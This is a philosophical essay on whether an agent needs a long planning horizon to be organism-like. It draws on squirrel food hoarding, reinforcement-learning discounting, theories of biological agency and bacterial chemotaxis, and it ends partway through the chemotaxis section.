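# Does an agent need a long planning horizon to count as organism-like?

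## The question and the terms needed to test it

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions when choosing what to do. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) uses a dog as an example in its section *Agent Design Space*. When the dog hears its owner call, it turns and runs to get a future reward. Plausibly, it does not act for goals months away, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year.

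Must a system plan far ahead, or care about its distant future, to be organism-like? A dog is no less an organism for having a short planning horizon, but the answer is less clear for a creature or machine that looks only one second ahead, or not at all. Here, a system is organism-like if, as in a living organism, its own activity keeps it going and some of its states are good or bad for its continuation. Running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium in this sense, while nothing is good or bad for a pebble.

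There is a decent intuition behind answering yes. Staying alive takes a long time, and most of what threatens an animal lies ahead of it. An animal that ate everything in October would starve in February. So anything that keeps itself going must somehow direct its behaviour at its own future, and looking ahead seems the obvious way to do that. The trouble is the word "somehow", which covers at least three different claims:

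- The long-horizon claim: an organism-like agent must consider consequences far into the future when it chooses.
- The represented-future claim: it must represent some future outcome, though the outcome may be only a moment away.
- The self-maintenance claim: it needs only responses that in fact serve its continuation, whether or not it represents anything that has yet to happen.

These run from most to least demanding, and an agent that meets one also meets those below it, at least if its planning benefits it. An organism that represents only the next two seconds would be a counterexample to the long-horizon claim but not to the represented-future claim. An organism that represents no future would be a counterexample to both.

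### Arguing from counterexamples

If a long planning horizon is necessary for being organism-like, then everything organism-like has one, so a single undoubted organism without one would show that it is not necessary. This test does not show whether long horizons are useful, common among large-brained animals, or good evidence that a thing is alive. It also leaves open whether a long horizon is enough by itself to make something organism-like. That seems unlikely, since a chess program can search many moves ahead but does not need food.

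Each counterexample rests on two premises, that the thing is an organism and that it lacks the feature, and which premise is harder to establish depends on the case. Nobody doubts that a bacterium is an organism, but it is hard to show that it does not represent the future. A programmer can often tell from a computer program's code how many steps ahead it searches, but people dispute whether the program resembles an organism. Programs therefore make poor counterexamples, though they are very good for showing that two features that usually occur together can occur separately.

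A counterexample must lack the capacity for long-horizon planning. A sleeping person plans nothing but still has that capacity. A species that never had the capacity is a stronger counterexample than an individual who lost it through injury, because a defender of the long-horizon claim can reply that the injured individual still belongs to a species whose members normally plan.

The argument's weak point is the definition of "organism-like", because either side could choose one that favors its own view, which would not be a fair test. If an organism-like agent must pursue goals by weighing their consequences over time, bacteria fail by definition, and no experiment on them could change that. The definition given above favors the opposite view. It mentions self-maintenance but not the future, so anyone who starts from it has already mostly accepted the self-maintenance claim.

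We can instead start from clear cases. Bacteria, wasps, jays and people are all organisms, and biologists classed them as such without first asking how far ahead they look. A definition of "organism-like" that excludes most living things defines something else, perhaps "person-like". A defender of long horizons could reply that the interesting resemblance is to agents, which act and are not merely alive, rather than to organisms as such. That is a fair reply, but it changes the question to one about agency, and theories of agency differ on how much looking ahead acting requires.

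### A squirrel buries a nut

Much of the confusion about organisms and the future comes from conflating three things: how long a behaviour takes to benefit the animal, how far ahead the animal represents events, and how much it values later outcomes. For example, burying a nut can benefit a squirrel months later, whether or not the squirrel represents that future meal or places much value on later food.

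The payoff delay is the time between a behaviour and its benefit, and it is long when squirrels hoard food. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022), a review of field and laboratory studies, explains hoarding as a way for tree squirrels, which do not hibernate, to survive the winter and compete in the winter breeding season. Some benefits take even longer. A buried seed that no squirrel retrieves may grow into a tree that provides food, though squirrels presumably do not bury seeds for that purpose.

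The planning horizon is a separate question. Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* concludes that instinct drives squirrels to store food, because young squirrels do it even if they have never lived through a winter. In a conversation recorded in Chedd's (2009) *Squirrels Bury Nuts, But Are They Planning Ahead?*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert explained that as the days get shorter, less light reaches the squirrel's eye and its brain runs a nut-burying program, much as a computer runs programs without knowing anything about the future. On this account, the squirrel makes an anticipatory response, in which a cue triggers a change that prepares the animal for a later event without the animal needing to picture that event.

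Gilbert also called the squirrel an automaton that does everything unconsciously, but the behaviour of young squirrels doesn't establish that. It shows that a squirrel can hoard without any memory of winter, though an old squirrel that has lived through several winters may still have some idea of what is coming. Squirrels also adjust how they cache food, so burying isn't a fixed reflex. Robin and Jacobs describe wild fox squirrels that judge the weight of a nut with special paw and head movements and then carry the heavier nuts farther. Grey squirrels turn their backs on other squirrels nearby and change the spacing of their caches. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, squirrels spent about 7.1 seconds covering a cache when other squirrels were present and 5.1 seconds when they were alone.

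That behaviour is flexible, but flexibility alone is not foresight, which means representing a particular future situation. The squirrel can sense both the nut's weight and the onlooker while it works. A harder case in the same review is the female North American red squirrel, which has larger litters ahead of a mast year, when trees produce an unusually heavy seed crop. Robin and Jacobs write that the females appear able to perceive the coming crop. If some sign in the trees triggers the larger litters, they are an anticipatory response whose benefit comes months later, and we cannot tell from the litters alone whether the squirrel represents anything more. The Psychologist gives a good general rule, that an action with future consequences shows foresight only if the animal performs it with the future in mind. Its example is hibernating mammals, which have never been awake in winter and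 so are unlikely to be acting out of fear of cold and hunger.

Valuation is how much weight an agent gives a later outcome relative to an earlier one. One could try to measure it by offering the squirrel one nut now or three in an hour. Even if it always takes the one, it will still bury nuts all autumn, so a strong preference for immediate food can coexist with behaviour that benefits the animal months later. The choice would also be poor evidence about foresight. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of episodic memory research in comparative psychology, relays the objection that in many environments later rewards are too patchy and uncertain to be worth waiting for. An animal that refuses to wait may be responding sensibly to that uncertainty.

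### How far ahead an agent plans

Poole and Mackworth divide agents into four classes by planning horizon. A non-planning agent does not consider the future when it decides what to do. A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages. For example, a doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans for two stages, the test and the treatment. If a finite-horizon planner looks only one step ahead, they call it greedy or myopic. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of steps that is not fixed in advance, like an agent that has to reach a location but cannot know how many moves it will take. An infinite-horizon planner plans to keep going forever.

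If Gilbert is right, the squirrel that stores food for winter does not plan. Neither does a reactive agent, which chooses by present or just-past input without representing future outcomes. A one-step agent satisfies the represented-future claim because it compares the immediate outcomes of its possible actions, but it fails the long-horizon claim because its horizon is about as short as possible.

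The textbook's example of the infinite-horizon class is the module that stabilises a legged robot. The module has to keep working even when the robot is stable, because the robot could still fall over. Organisms do something similar when they hold their temperature or salt balance steady. A simple version of the module could perhaps do its job by correcting whatever tilt it senses at the moment. "Infinite" would then describe how long the task lasts and leave open how far ahead the module looks.

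Poole and Mackworth add that the parts of one agent may have different horizons. Their delivery robot has an infinite horizon for staying upright, an indefinite one for fetching coffee and a finite one for planning its working hours. An animal also has many processes going on at once, so it may be a mistake to look for a single horizon.

### How much the future counts

Valuation has a standard mathematics. The textbook's section *Decision Processes* gives the usual form for a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on:

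V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

V is the value of the whole stream now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but here not including) 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is called exponential discounting. With γ = 0, the agent's valuation is myopic, meaning that it gives no weight to anything beyond the next step. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its value.

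The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, call this sum the effective horizon, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) use the same formula to get horizons ranging from two steps at γ = 0.5 to roughly 500 at γ = 0.998.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight, although the name can suggest a cutoff. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, but about 35% of the total weight lies further out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon differently, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the weight. At γ = 0.9, this gives 29 steps if ε is 5% and 44 if it is 1%. A step may also last a millisecond or a year, so "long horizon" means little unless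 the definition and the length of a step are specified.

People and other animals mostly do not discount exponentially. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a wealth of evidence shows humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounting hyperbolically instead, a finding that rests on experiments with choices between sooner and later rewards. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the formula, which it credits to the psychologist James Mazur:

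V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the value of the delayed reward now, A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k is a constant for how fast value falls as the delay grows. The two curves can agree closely over short delays and then part company:

| Delay in steps | Value kept, exponential (γ = 0.9) | Value kept, hyperbolic (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | 35% | 33% |
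| 30 | 4% | 14% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 11% |

Adding the same delay to two rewards can reverse a hyperbolic discounter's preference, but never an exponential discounter's. With these numbers, both kinds of discounter prefer 60 units now to 100 units in ten steps. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty steps, the exponential discounter values the smaller at about 2.5 and the larger at 1.5. It still prefers the smaller reward, because equal added delay shrinks both values in the same proportion. The hyperbolic discounter values them at 8.6 and 11.1, so it prefers the larger reward, then switches back once the thirty steps have passed. Such reversals are well documented, and a single exponential curve cannot produce them.

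A short-lived creature may need to give the distant future little weight to keep itself going, so steep discounting need not be a failure to take its own future seriously. Poole and Mackworth note that the discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the agent keeps going at each step. An animal with a 90% chance of surviving each step has about a 35% chance of living to collect a reward ten steps away, so 35% is the correct weight for that reward. Hyperbolic discounting fits the same reading if the animal does not know how dangerous its world is, a result that *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* credits to Sozou in 1998. An animal that has survived a long wait has probably been living in one of the safer worlds, so far-off rewards deserve more weight than a single fixed risk of death would give them. If the possible death rates follow an exponential distribution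 with mean k, averaging over them gives a reward at delay D a weight of exactly 1/(1 + kD).

This arithmetic doesn't require an agent to picture anything. Samiei and colleagues call the discount factor a control on the "planning horizon", a common term in their field, but the programs in their experiments keep a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. Past rewards have shaped those numbers, and the program mostly chooses the action with the highest number for its current situation. A γ close to 1 makes distant rewards count for more in the table, but the program still never runs through the steps ahead. Conversely, a person can picture distant consequences and give them little weight, like a smoker who can describe lung disease in detail but lights another cigarette.

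An observer also cannot simply infer an agent's discount factor, γ, from its choice. In a small example from Samiei and colleagues, an agent picks one of two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then takes 50 away, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1, the right branch is worth 4.5 and the agent goes left because it gives the later 50 little weight. At γ = 0.5, the right branch is worth 12.5 and the agent goes right. At γ = 0.9, the right branch is again worth 4.5 and the agent goes left, this time because the final loss counts almost as much as the gain.

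## Which accounts of agency require looking ahead

Asking about agents instead of organisms may strengthen the case for long horizons, depending on which account of agency we use. Some accounts are theories of life, while others are theories of action, mind or consciousness. Even if consciousness requires a model of the future, it doesn't follow that a yeast cell needs one.

### Four concepts of agent

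The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent. He doesn't sort them by planning horizon, but his definitions imply the last column of this table.

| Concept | What makes something an agent | Examples | Future it must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | It does things, as opposed to having things done to it | A swimming bacterium, a beating heart | None |
| Intelligent (from AI) | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response | A thermostat, a plant growing towards light | None |
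| Rational (from economics) | Its choices are consistent enough to look like the pursuit of one goal | A bird choosing a mate, if its choices are consistent | None beyond what the options themselves involve |
| Intentional (from philosophy) | Beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour | A person, and perhaps some other animals | The outcome it intends, however near |

Okasha illustrates the minimal concept of agency with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A captive rat that moves its paw towards a lever to get food has done something, whereas if a scientist moves the paw, something has happened to the rat. The difference is roughly whether the immediate cause of the movement lies inside the rat, and by that standard many machines are agents too.

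The AI concept of an agent includes reflex agents, whose behaviour depends only on what they currently sense. Some intelligent agents also learn, search and plan, but the concept doesn't require these abilities. Okasha thinks that virtually all organisms qualify as agents in this sense.

Economic rationality is mostly a matter of consistency, so it requires little concern for the future. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An agent with a discount factor of zero can satisfy that rule, and unlike a hyperbolic discounter, it never reverses a preference as time passes.

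Intentional agency requires representing an outcome, but reaching for a glass of water is an intentional action and takes about a second. The concept therefore fits the claim that agency requires representing the future, but it does not support the claim that agency requires a long planning horizon.

Okasha finds that none of the four concepts captures what distinguishes organisms. The AI concept comes closest, but it also covers single cells in a body, the immune system and thermostats. He suggests that the missing ingredient is autonomy, so he would add autonomy rather than foresight to a reflex agent to make it organism-like.

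He also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the practice of treating them as agents to explain how they evolved. For example, a biologist might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. This is literally true only if the rat has foresight, but it works as shorthand for why natural selection favoured the behaviour whether or not she has any.

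### Acting without foresight

*Biological Autonomy* (2015), by Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, presents a theory of life that includes a theory of agency, and neither requires an organism to represent anything that hasn't happened yet. Moreno and Mossio start from the fact that an organism's parts wear out and the organism has to replace them. A cell's membrane, for example, keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help make the membrane. They call this mutual dependence closure of constraints, where a constraint is any structure that channels a process, such as a membrane or an enzyme. On their account, agency is the activity by which an organism manages its exchanges with its surroundings so as to keep itself going. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium is acting in this sense, and so is a rabbit looking for food.

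Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde offer a theory of agency proper in *Defining Agency* (2009). They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings. An observer decides where a cloud ends, but a cell builds its own boundary.
- Asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and changes how it interacts with its surroundings. A leaf in the wind only gets pushed around.
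- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by some standard, so it can succeed or fail.

They argue that even very simple protocells, the hypothetical forerunners of living cells, can meet all three. A thermostat can also fail, by letting the room get cold, but a designer chose the target temperature, and the thermostat's existence doesn't depend on maintaining it.

Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity, from 2005, is the nearest this tradition comes to requiring foresight. A system that only rebuilds itself will die when conditions change, so an adaptive system must also detect whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and correct course. It can do this without predicting anything. Suppose a cell dies when its sugar store drops below 2 units, and the store stands at 5 and is falling by 1 a minute. The cell has three minutes left, but it doesn't need to calculate that.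 It only needs a mechanism that responds to low or falling sugar, and both the level and the rate of fall are facts about the present or the recent past.

The word "goal" causes similar trouble, because an unreached goal lies in the organism's future. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left or right, the cheetah would have turned the same way. We can explain each turn by the goal, because catching the gazelle required that turn at that point. An amoeba hunting smaller cells shows a similar pattern, although it relies on chemical sensing and has no brain. In Fulda's view, biological agency doesn't require mental capacities, so an organism can have a goal without picturing it. Whether it has a goal depends on what it would do if things went differently.

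How far off a goal lies also depends on how we describe the behaviour. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that a cheetah's goal may equally be to catch prey or to produce offspring, which have very different timescales. The cheetah does the same thing under both descriptions, so naming the more distant goal doesn't show that it has a longer planning horizon.

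Bourrat and Barron use a test that doesn't depend on representation. To decide whether something is a candidate for having goals, they imagine moving it to a random spot in its normal environment and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. A gene moved about in a cell wouldn't copy itself, and most organs would die unless a surgeon reconnected them. Free-living cells, most whole organisms and honey bee colonies would do both. They admit the test is crude, and it depends on what we count as the normal environment. But biologists can run it without knowing how far ahead the thing looks.

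Philosophical accounts of action usually begin with people, but at least two also apply to much simpler animals. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt contrasts a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by strings. The legs may move in the same way, but only the first spider is guiding them. Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is under way, not because of the mental events that came before it. In another of his examples, a driver coasting downhill may never touch the brake or the wheel, but he is in charge of the car's movement because he is ready to intervene. On this view, action depends more on present guidance than on the past or the future, though the driver presumably has some idea of where the road goes.

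Tyler Burge's "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) is stricter about which organisms act. Burge attributes agency to whole organisms, not to their parts, and his test is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism. He excludes bacteria but includes the paramecium, a larger single-celled swimmer, because it moves by coordinating the beating of its cilia. The test requires neither perception nor planning, so his exclusion of bacteria doesn't support the view that agency requires a long horizon.

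### A future that is about to arrive

Hans Jonas's theory of life in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) gives the future a larger role. An organism has to keep replacing the matter it consists of, so its existence is never secure. Jonas describes even simple organisms as concerned with continuing to exist, and he thinks this concern gives them a time horizon. That horizon is extremely short, though, extending only to the next moment, which the organism reaches by satisfying its present want.

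Animals face a longer gap than plants between needing something and getting it. A plant's roots usually touch what they absorb, while a predator sees its meal at a distance and must keep wanting it throughout the chase. Jonas links movement, perception and emotion to bridging that distance. If he is right, some animals need desires that last for minutes or hours, which is very different from imagining next winter.

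How much Jonas requires of a bacterium depends on what he means by "concern". If concern implies some sort of feeling, we can't check whether bacteria have it. If it means only that bacteria behave in ways that keep them alive, his account requires no more looking ahead than Moreno and Mossio's. Fulda quotes Jonas as calling purposiveness "in the first place a dynamic character of a certain mode of existence", which fits the second reading a little better.

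In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to the model's predictions about a later time. He thought organisms were full of such systems. His definition resembles the represented-future claim, but he required little of a model. A tree that drops its leaves as the days shorten is anticipatory in his sense, because short days reliably come before cold ones and the tree's physiology embodies that connection. Like the squirrel's response to shortening days, this takes no foresight, so Rosen's theory requires only anticipatory responses of organisms.

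López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build on Rosen and make anticipation the point at which agency begins. They separate four conditions that other writers run together:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the structures on which its own existence depends.
- Goal-directedness: its organisation steers it towards states in which it can survive.
- Agency: an internal, anticipatory structure changes how it interacts with its surroundings before the relevant future state has arrived.
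- Open-endedness: it can rebuild the very range of possibilities that matter to it, for example by evolving a new sense.

A system that restores itself only after something has gone wrong is thus goal-directed but not an agent, even if it keeps itself alive. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because someone else chose what it measures and what counts as success. Being affected by the past isn't enough for agency, because chemical systems that don't maintain themselves can also be affected by their past.

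This is a stronger requirement than that of Barandiaran and colleagues, and López-Díaz and Gershenson try to make it measurable. Their anticipatory modulation index is

AMI = L(A | S, E, H, V) − L(A | S, E, H, V, I)

L is the error in predicting the system's present action (A). The first term is the error when the observer knows what the system senses (S), its environment (E), its history (H) and the variables its survival depends on (V). The second is the error when the observer also knows certain internal variables (I) that may encode future possibilities. If knowing I cuts the error from 0.9 to 0.6, the index is 0.3, and the internal variables help explain the action beyond what S, E, H and V explain.

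A positive index wouldn't settle much by itself, because an internal variable might improve the prediction by carrying a trace of the past that the observer failed to record. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also want researchers to disrupt the internal variables, control for general damage, and test whether the system gets worse at acting for its future survival. An internal daily clock might well pass both tests, since it can prepare an organism for dawn without representing the dawn. The index also sets no minimum distance into the future, so an organism that prepares for the next ten seconds can satisfy it as well as one that prepares for spring. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their proposed measures as a first step and hold that no single one is sufficient.

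### Modelling the consequences of action

In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account, only mind and consciousness require looking ahead. He describes a living thing as a system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, such as being warm and fed. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the system in that state. On this theory, everything that stays alive, including a virus, tends to keep its surprise low. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) proposes that a mind comes into being only when a system's model of the world has "temporal thickness", meaning that it extends into the past and the future. He argues that an action's consequences come after it, so inferring them requires a model of the future.

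Lowering surprise now is different from lowering the surprise an action is expected to bring. Take a simplified creature that spends 90% of its time fed and 10% starving. Being fed has a surprise of 0.11 and starving 2.30. If the creature stays put, it has a 50% chance of starving, which gives an expected surprise of 1.20. If it moves on, the chance is 20% and the expected surprise is 0.54. A creature with a thick model can compare the two actions and move. A creature without one may also move, if it has a reflex that happens to work, but it doesn't compare the actions.

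Friston illustrates this with a virus and a vegan. Both keep to their characteristic states, but only the vegan can simulate several futures and select one. He denies that evolution is conscious on the same ground, since natural selection acts only on organisms that already exist, not on imagined ones. He also notes that an unconscious person responds only with reflexes, which deal with surprise in the "here and now".

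Friston calls systems with thick models agents, so he does connect agency with the future. However, he sets no minimum thickness and never makes thickness a condition of being alive. One of his illustrations could mislead readers because it concerns how long a system takes to return to a state, not how far ahead it looks. He drinks a latte in the park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, while a virus doesn't last long enough to have annual habits. A perennial plant also returns to a state each year when it flowers in spring, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't anticipate flowering.

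The theory also has trouble with simple systems. Friston's own first example of a system with measurable, lasting characteristics is a drop of oil in water, which he admits is not very interesting. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that pendulums and candles may also fit this kind of description, and that it doesn't distinguish systems that produce and repair themselves. Friston also argues that systems with thick models must choose actions that minimise expected surprise, because otherwise they couldn't exist. But a system could survive equally well on good reflexes, so the argument doesn't show that survival requires a thick model.

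The later paper *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) divides behaviour into three kinds: reactive, sentient and intentional. A reflex or a thermostat is reactive. Sentient behaviour depends on predicting what the agent will sense if it acts in a certain way. Intentional behaviour aims at a particular end state, possibly many steps away. The paper suggests that insects might be capable of sentient behaviour and mammals of intentional behaviour. "Sentient" is a technical term here, and the paper leaves open whether it has anything to do with felt experience.

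The formulas show how short the sentient agent's horizon can be. It chooses a course of action, u, with probability

P(u) = σ(−G)

where σ is a function that turns scores into probabilities and G is the expected cost of the action, in terms of both unwanted and uncertain outcomes. In the version they give, G depends on the observation just one step ahead. Such an agent satisfies the represented-future claim while being about as short-sighted as a planner can be.

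An intentional agent chooses with probability

P(u) = σ(−G − H)

The extra term, H, penalises actions that make no progress towards the goal. The agent works out H by reasoning backwards from the goal. In a maze, it marks the squares from which it could reach the exit in one move, then those from which it could do so in two, and so on until it reaches its own position. It can then avoid dead ends without searching forward through every possible route. Friston and colleagues report that their agents could reach distant goals while planning only a few steps forward. An agent that has a distant goal therefore need not search forward all the way to it.

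Friston and colleagues also classify a program as reactive if it looks up the best action in a table of learned values, so Samiei and colleagues' programs would count as reactive even with a discount factor close to 1.

### Goals of different sizes, and plans

The biologist Michael Levin sets no minimum planning horizon. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes his "cognitive light cone", a measure of the largest goals a system can represent and pursue. It covers how far away those goals lie in space and time, how far back the system's memory goes, and several other dimensions. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. This is a theory of intelligence, which Pezzulo and Levin understand as flexible problem-solving, and in it a longer horizon makes an organism more capable.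 They estimate that individual cells remember and anticipate over minutes.

They also note that the dimensions need not go together. A honey bee can navigate towards places across a fairly large area while having limited temporal depth. That is a good reason not to treat the light cone as a single number. Another is that the size of a goal could reflect a long payoff delay without a long planning horizon. Pezzulo and Levin use "goal" for any set point that a system works towards, so when an axolotl's cells rebuild a lost limb, the finished limb is the goal. Regrowing it takes weeks, but the cells need not anticipate anything that far ahead, since each may respond only to its neighbours' current signals.

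The philosopher Michael Bratman treats the more distant future as essential, but only to one kind of agent. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people are planning agents. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Thursday has settled a question, and that decision shapes others. She has to find a way to the airport, and she can't accept a dinner invitation at home for Thursday night. The plan is partial, because she can leave the details for later, and fairly stable, because she won't reconsider the whole trip every hour. It lets her coordinate her actions over time and with other people.

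Bratman allows for agents that pursue goals in light of how they take the world to be without planning ahead, and he includes many nonhuman animals among them. His theory therefore provides the best example for the claim that agency requires a long horizon, but it doesn't support that claim for agents in general. Even for planning agents, he explains how intentions fit together over time without specifying how far ahead someone must plan. Anyone who cites Bratman to show that a bee isn't an agent would be mistaking an account of what is special about people for a definition of acting.

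### Does calling organisms agents explain anything?

All of this assumes that the concept of agency applies outside psychology, which the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco disputes. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a concept for human behaviour, and that extending it to all of biology risks crediting all life with a hidden self-awareness.

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other involves mental representations of goals, and perhaps very few lineages have it. They argue that once these are separated, yeast, ferns and mammals have nothing else in common for a notion of biological agency to explain. Behaviour alone also doesn't reveal an organism's goal. If a stem cell fails to differentiate and dies, we could say that it missed its goal or that dying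 was its goal. Multicellular organisms reliably die from many different starting points, yet nobody thinks death is their goal.

They are especially critical of the idea, which Levin favours, that agency comes in degrees. Birds evolved flight gradually, but it doesn't help to say that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could already fly a little. This is a fair warning about the light cone. If "anticipation" means minutes of chemical memory in a cell and a century of economic policy in a person, we need evidence that the two share more than the word. The warning doesn't refute the gradual view, since some capacities do come in degrees, and how far ahead an animal can predict may be one of them.

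In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error, because they treat agency as a rival explanation to mechanism and natural selection when it is a phenomenon for both to explain. Nobody objects to the concept of photosynthesis because light absorption and electron transfer already account for it. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase one. That may depend on how hungry the fox is, whether it has young to look after and how likely it thinks a catch is. Ball wants a theory of how organisms combine such factors.

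I find this reply stronger on foxes than on simple organisms. 

Ball says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its target much as the fox does, but phages can't swim and mostly drift into bacteria. A white blood cell would have been a better example, since it senses bacteria and chases them. Ball also concedes that nothing yet justifies saying that all organisms choose based on desires.

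Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They argue that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a full mechanical one and can suggest hypotheses, but that it can also leave out critical details and lead biologists to the wrong conclusion.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* concedes more to the sceptics. A robot lawnmower doesn't cause its own behaviour, because its designer decided in advance what it would do, and natural selection may have done the same for much of what organisms do. The paper therefore reserves agency for cases in which inherited goals leave the choice open and the organism has to weigh several of them. It applies the term "deliberation" to bacteria moving along chemical gradients as well as to mate choice, so the term doesn't seem to require looking ahead.

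The paper argues that no inherited set of commands could cover every case, relying on a 1999 theorem by Madani and colleagues about decisions made with incomplete information. The theorem concerns finding the best plan when the number of steps has no fixed limit. When the limit is fixed, an algorithm can always find the best plan. In either case, the theorem does not show that no set of rules could cover an organism's actual behaviour. This part of the argument therefore fails, and it would fail most clearly for organisms that look only a short way ahead.

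If DiFrisco and Gawne are right, bacteria and wasps may not be agents, but they are still organisms, so the long-horizon claim about organisms gets no support. One of their examples does challenge the self-maintenance claim. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. An organism's behaviour therefore doesn't always help it survive. But the male still had to keep himself alive until the breeding season by feeding, breathing and repairing his body, which is all that the self-maintenance claim should require. A longer planning horizon wouldn't make him any more of an organism, and if he used it to look after himself, he would probably leave fewer offspring.

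## Bacteria that climb gradients and prepare for change

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, but it can swim towards food. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and they know which seconds of the cell's past affect what it does next. Burge does not count bacteria as agents, but they are organisms, so we can use them to test the claim that an agent needs a long planning horizon to be organism-like.

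### Runs and tumbles

*A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes how the cell swims. It has about six thin, helical filaments, each with its own rotary motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run", which lasts about a second on average. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. Then it runs again in a new, more or less random direction.

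Without a chemical gradient, the cell wanders. In a gradient of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, runs towards higher concentrations last longer, while runs in the opposite direction keep their usual length. The cell therefore spends more time swimming up the gradient than down it, and drifts towards the source without steering.

The cell lengthens the right runs by comparing concentrations of attractant over time. Comparing its front with its back wouldn't work, because a moving cell always absorbs slightly more at the front, so every direction would seem to lead to more attractant. Berg describes a 1974 experiment in which he and a colleague used an enzyme to produce attractant throughout a solution, so the concentration rose everywhere at once. The cells' runs became longer in every direction, although no place was better than any other.

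### Four seconds of memory

*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (Segall, Block and Berg, 1986) used tethered cells to measure how far back in time the comparison reaches. To tether a cell, researchers break off most of a filament and stick the remaining stub to glass with an antibody. The motor then spins the whole cell instead of the filament, so a microscope shows which way it is turning. A tiny pipette a few micrometres away releases attractant when a current passes through it, timed to within a few milliseconds.

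After a brief pulse of attractant, the probability of counterclockwise rotation, which would make a free cell run, rose quickly. It returned to normal after about a second, stayed below normal for another three seconds, and then recovered. This curve shows how the cell weights past concentrations. Normal cells give the past second a positive weight, meaning that attractant sensed then makes running more likely now, and the three seconds before it a negative weight. They therefore respond to the difference between recent and earlier concentrations. The responses to steps, ramps and waves of attractant fitted the same pattern, once the researchers allowed for thresholds.

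Mutants without the genes *cheR* and *cheB* can't make this comparison, because they lack the enzymes that add methyl groups to the cell's receptors and remove them. This slow process normally supplies the negative weights. The mutants still weight the past second much as normal cells do, but after a small step up in attractant, they failed to adapt over periods of up to 12 seconds. In mutants with a defect in another gene, *cheZ*, the weighting instead stretches back at least 40 seconds.

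### One cell lengthens its run

A simplified version of the calculation treats each second as a block:

D = c₁ − (c₂ + c₃ + c₄)/3

Here c₁ is the average concentration over the past second, c₂ is the average over the second before that, and so on. Suppose a cell has encountered concentrations of 10, 11, 12 and 13 units over the past four seconds. The latest value is 13 and the earlier three average 11, so D = 2.

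In a computer simulation, Berg used a simple rule to turn this difference, D, into behaviour. A positive difference lowers the chance of tumbling in proportion, while a negative one has no effect and leaves the average run at one second. For example, suppose the cell tumbles 1 − 0.25D times per second when D is positive, with 0.25 chosen for illustration. If D = 2, the rate halves and the average run doubles to two seconds. If the rate stays there, the cell's chance of running for at least another two seconds rises from 14% to 37%.

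| Past four seconds, oldest first | D | Average run | What a *cheR cheB* mutant has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13 (improving) | +2 | 2 seconds | 13 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 (steady) | 0 | 1 second | 13 |
| 16, 15, 14, 13 (worsening) | −2 | 1 second | 13 |

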